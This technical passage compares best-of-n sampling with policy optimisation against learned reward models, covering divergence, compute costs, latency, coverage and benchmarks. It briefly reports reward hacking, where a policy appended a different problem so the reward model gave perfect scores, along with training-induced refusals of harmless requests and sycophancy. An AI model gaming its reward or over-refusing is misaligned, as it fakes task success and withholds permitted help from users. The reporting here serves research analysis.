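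For Llama 2, Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before further rounds of training. Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that a reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked those answers more accurately than one trained only on other models' answers, which supports the idea behind this method. But those answers came from the policy before optimisation, so the result doesn't show how much retraining the reward model delays a later decline in answer quality.

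Better data can also target the top of the ranking, where errors do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Chasing the Tail*. They wrote rubrics by comparing excellent answers with one another, so that the criteria would separate the best answers from the merely good ones, and reported that policies trained on these rubrics overoptimised substantially less. *EvoRS* describes updating a rubric's criteria during training, which applies the idea of retraining to rubrics.

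Retraining the reward model requires work that the other methods avoid. People have to label new answers in every round, and the policy may exploit a new weakness as soon as the old one is fixed. The new reward model may also use a different scale, so the developer has to normalise the scores again. New labels don't correct errors that the labellers themselves make, such as approving of flattery, which probably contributed to the GPT-4o update's sycophancy.

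## Best-of-n or policy optimisation: how they compare

A developer with a reward model and a starting policy can use either best-of-n sampling or policy optimisation, and must decide how to allocate computation between them. The classic direct comparison is Gao and colleagues' gold reward model experiment, which used both best-of-n and PPO.

### Quality at equal divergence and at equal score

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n looks far more efficient than PPO. PPO had to move much further from the reference policy to reach its peak gold score, and further still before that score began to fall. Best-of-n's divergence grows slowly, roughly with $\log n$, whereas each PPO step changes the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

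That doesn't make best-of-n the better method, because divergence can come from changes that don't affect quality. Suppose training teaches a policy to open every answer with "Great question!", which the reference policy does once in 1,000 answers, and changes nothing else. The divergence is $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000, but the answers are no better. Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their main runs, so nothing discouraged this kind of drift.

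Researchers also calculate the two divergences differently. Coste and colleagues used the standard formula for best-of-n, which gave 8.4 nats for best-of-12,500. For PPO they averaged half the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and some runs passed 150 nats. Their estimator is less noisy than the usual one but overestimates large divergences. In the "Great question!" example it would give 23.9 nats instead of 6.9.

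Gao and colleagues therefore also compared gold scores at equal proxy scores, where the two methods looked much more alike. Early on, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold score than best-of-n, so it needed a higher proxy score to get the same improvement in gold score. PPO later achieved a higher peak gold score. One plausible reason is that training can reach good answers that best-of-n would almost never draw.

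This suggests using best-of-n for a modest improvement and policy optimisation for the largest improvement a reward model can support. But the experiment used GPT-3 models and mostly default PPO settings, and other early results favoured best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues tried both methods, and their best system used best-of-64. Amini and colleagues found that best-of-100 beat PPO on summaries.

### How many samples one trained answer is worth

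Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the methods in a more practical unit, the number of samples from the untrained model that are worth one from the trained model. The experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it trained with a form of GRPO. The training reward was an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions, not a learned preference score. For each of 398 new prompts, a vision-language model picked one of 16 images from the untrained generator.

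Four fifths of the prompts didn't specify a position, and on these best-of-16 was about as good as one image from the trained model. The rest asked for an arrangement such as one object to the left of another. People found a correct image among eight from the untrained model for 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Across all prompts, people judged best-of-16 worse than one image from the trained model, by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another.

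Much of the difference came from the picker. A perfect picker would have needed about eight untrained images to match one trained image, but the actual picker fell short even with 32. A picker almost five times larger reduced the gap people saw to 2.3 points, although part of that reduction may be chance.

The measured gap also depended on the judge. In the first human check, the gap was about twice as large with an automatic judge similar to the training reward as with human judges, and there was no gap with a judge similar to the picker. Comparing the two methods therefore requires judges that resemble neither the training reward nor the picker, preferably people.

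Comparisons on language models often assume a perfect selector, which is the best case for sampling. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, did the same for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Both studies used exact checks as the reward. In the table, best of n succeeds if at least one of the n answers is correct.

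| Benchmark | n | Untrained, one answer (%) | Untrained, best of n (%) | Trained, one answer (%) | Trained, best of n (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition maths | 16 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 | 16 | 71.1 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| CodeContests | 128 | 21.1 | 54.1 | 25.7 | 51.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 21.1 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 49.3 |

Sampling from the untrained model with a perfect selector beats a single answer from the trained model by a wide margin on three of the four benchmarks, and narrowly loses on MATH-500. A learned reward model would select worse answers than a perfect selector, so sampling with one would compare less favourably than it does in the table.

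### When training pays for itself

Let $T$ be the cost of training, measured in single-answer generations, and let $Q$ be the number of queries the model will answer. Ignoring the cost of scoring, best-of-n costs $nQ$ and the trained policy costs $T + Q$. Best-of-n is therefore cheaper when

$$nQ < T + Q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \frac{T}{n-1}.$$

Suppose the model writes a million answers during training, and scoring them and updating the weights takes three times as much computation as writing them. Then $T$ is 4 million.

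| $n$ | Queries at which training breaks even |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,333,000 |
| 16 | 267,000 |
| 64 | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 |

The comparison is fair only if $n$ is large enough for best-of-n to match the trained policy's quality. If 16 draws are enough, a service with 100,000 queries shouldn't train a policy. If it takes 1,000 draws, the low end of what Sun and colleagues expected for matching the best trained policies, the savings on sampling make up for the training after very few queries.

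Scoring adds to the compute that best-of-n uses. If scoring an answer takes a tenth as much compute as writing it, the break-even point for $n = 16$ drops to 241,000 queries. The trained policy uses more compute if its answers are longer. On AIME, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained wrote 6,504 tokens per answer, compared with 3,248 before training. If each answer from the trained policy takes twice as much compute, the break-even point without scoring rises to 286,000 queries.

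The developer also has to pay for training again whenever the base model changes. A model that handles 1,000 queries a day for six months answers about 180,000 in total, so best-of-16 would be cheaper than this training run.

For the image generator, Bhatnagar estimates that the compute saved compared with best-of-16 offsets every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. That implies a saving of 27 GPU-seconds per prompt. Very large values of $n$ are practical only for research. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 GPU-minutes per prompt, with a language model of just 1.4 billion parameters.

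### Latency and memory

Best-of-n adds a delay even with enough GPUs to write all the answers at once, because the user has to wait for the longest one. If answers average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100 and their lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of 16 averages 577 tokens. The user then waits 44% longer than for an average single answer, plus the time for scoring. A trained policy can show its answer as it writes, though the answer may take longer to finish if training has made it longer.

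Best-of-n also takes up memory for as long as the service runs. The reward model and each of the $n$ unfinished answers need memory, so one GPU can serve fewer users. Policy optimisation needs more memory than best-of-n during training, but afterwards only the policy has to stay loaded.

### Answers the untrained model rarely writes

Huang and colleagues proved that coverage limits every method that selects from a fixed model's answers. Policy optimisation starts under the same limit, because it can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled. But each update makes a good answer more likely to appear in the next batch, so the limit loosens as training goes on.

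If a correct answer has a probability of one in 1,000, best-of-n needs about 3,000 draws to be reasonably sure of finding it each time someone asks the question. Policy optimisation needs to sample the answer only a few times during training. In a group of 16 answers with one success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 3.9, so a single update can raise its probability noticeably.

Training can also carry gains from one prompt to another. Imagine a problem that takes three steps, each of which the model gets right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier, one-step problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the three-step problem 73% of the time, even if it never sampled a correct solution to that problem during training. Best-of-n doesn't carry gains over, because it starts afresh on every prompt.

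None of this helps if the policy never succeeds at anything relevant. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal argument that a family of these algorithms can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a little help from a teacher on problems just beyond its reach, so that some attempts succeed. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did. A learned reward model gives failed answers different scores, but training then moves the policy towards whichever wrong answer scores highest.

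Researchers disagree about whether training ever produces answers that the base model couldn't. The evidence comes mostly from exact checks, and much of it suggests that training doesn't. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, although the paper also found a modest gain in reasoning from sustained training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's single-answer accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The coding results in the table show the same reversal at 128 attempts.

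Other results suggest that training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. On tasks that required one search to build on the result of another, a model in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) solved a net four more problems after reinforcement learning and four fewer after training on expert examples. Reinforcement learning brought no gain on pure reasoning. The paper tested one 7-billion-parameter model with 200 training problems, so a difference of four problems is weak evidence. After training, Bhatnagar's image generator solved 20 prompts that the untrained version missed in 128 tries, and missed only three that the untrained version solved.

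These experiments can't easily distinguish answers a generator never produces from those it rarely produces. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has an 88% chance of not appearing in 128 draws, and a 36% chance of not appearing in 1,024. When Bhatnagar gave the untrained generator 1,024 tries at the 20 prompts, it solved half of them. Training probably helps mostly by making answers that were already possible much more frequent. For a user who gets one answer, that is as useful as a new ability, and best-of-n could not provide it at any practical $n$.

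Policy optimisation's wider reach also extends to bad answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a model against a reward model that judges solutions, and the policy learned to append a different problem to its answer. The reward model then assessed the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero. Best-of-16 would have exploited this flaw only if the starting model already tended to append problems. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that training on imperfect rewards created failures that the starting model didn't have, such as refusing harmless requests.

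### What each method needs from the reward model

Best-of-n needs a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, particularly the best ones. Razin and colleagues showed that policy optimisation also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Bagirov and colleagues found a similar effect with unit tests. When a program earned a reward only for passing every test, training lowered single-answer success on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2%. When the reward was the share of tests passed, success rose to 25.7%. The stricter reward can be used to pick a correct program from a batch, but it gives every failed program the same score, however many tests the program passed.

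A reward model's benchmark score is therefore a better guide to its usefulness for best-of-n sampling than for policy optimisation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety and other qualities. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then tested whether the scores predicted success in practice.

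In a test of best-of-n sampling, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, and 113 reward models each chose among them. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions were the best single predictor of that quality.

To test policy optimisation, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same model against 17 reward models. The worst reward models on the benchmark gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, even some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved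 the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

The reported PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. The similar results for middling and good reward models therefore don't show that both would withstand equally long training. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that the original RewardBench was an even weaker guide to results after training. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results.

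Training is harder to predict partly because it changes the answers that the reward model scores. Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of five reward models. The variance between the five scores almost tripled during the run, even with error-free training labels. Combining the scores pessimistically was enough to prevent overoptimisation in best-of-n, up to 12,500 draws. With PPO, preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

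Retraining the reward model as the policy moves should help, and Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate by how much. If a run covers a distance $d$ (the square root of the divergence) in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model. With the constants from the earlier example, a run that gains 1.79 with one reward model would gain another 1.24 with two. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the reference.

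### Changing the strength of optimisation

With best-of-$n$, a program can change $n$ for every query, drawing one answer to a greeting and 64 to a question about a contract. It can also use different reward models for different customers. If the reward model has a serious flaw, the developer can restore the original model by setting $n$ to 1. Best-of-$n$ also makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely. A harmful answer that the model writes once in a million draws can therefore reach users at most 16 times in a million with best-of-16, even if the reward model gives it the highest score.

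Training changes every answer, including those that were already fine. In the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, 16 answers had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards, when the usual one was "Alright, I have this problem". The trained model also used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. A developer who dislikes such a side effect has to train again or go back to older weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

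Training changes the model permanently, which is an advantage when a developer gives the model to others. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour but not a selection step that runs on the developer's servers.

### Using both methods together

Best-of-n usually still helps after training. In the table of language models above, choosing perfectly among several answers from a trained model beats taking a single answer on every benchmark, and doubles the success rate on AIME and CodeContests. Bhatnagar's picker, an ordinary vision-language model, also improved the trained image generator's results.

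Training can lower a model's best-of-n score when n is large if it makes the answers less varied. If training raises the average quality of answers by one standard deviation but halves their spread, best-of-16 with a perfect selector scores 1.88 standard deviations above the original average on the trained model and 1.77 on the original. With best-of-64, the original is ahead, at 2.34 against 2.17. The coding results fit this pattern, since training helped the model when it gave one answer but hurt it at 128. On AIME and MATH-500, however, the trained model was still well ahead at 16 answers.

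A developer can avoid much of this loss by training for the best of several answers, as Chow and colleagues and *InfAlign* do. The version in *The Best of N Worlds* works with graded scores. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the program forms every subset of size $k$. To calculate an answer's new reward, the program adds up the highest score from each subset that contains the answer, then divides by the total number of subsets.

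Suppose four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and $k = 2$. There are six pairs, and each answer is in three of them. The new rewards are 0.33, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.50. The two weakest answers get the same reward because they share one pair and the best score in each of their other pairs comes from a stronger answer. Only the top answer is above the average of 0.38, so the policy learns to write an occasional excellent answer instead of making all its answers slightly better. On coding tasks, this method raised the expected best score by up to 3.7 points over other training methods.

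Training a policy against a learned reward model pushes it towards answers that the model overrates. If best-of-n then uses the same model, it picks the most overrated of those answers. A separately trained scorer or an exact check is more likely to catch them.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few queries, or a base model that will soon change | Best-of-n | Training wouldn't pay for itself |
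| Millions of similar queries | Policy optimisation | Each answer needs one generation |
| Users read answers as they appear | Policy optimisation | No wait for other candidates |
| Good answers turn up within a few dozen draws, and a reliable check can find them | Best-of-n | Selection gets most of the gain |
| Good answers are rarer than one in 1,000 | Policy optimisation, with a teacher's help if none appear | Sampling costs too much per query |
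| A new reward model with unknown weaknesses | Best-of-n with a small $n$ | Limited damage, and easy to switch off |
| An off-the-shelf reward model from another model family | Best-of-n | Benchmark scores predict success better |
| Regular new comparisons of the policy's own answers | Policy optimisation | The reward model can keep up with the policy |
| Important queries to a model that is already trained | Both, with a separate scorer | Selection still adds a large gain |
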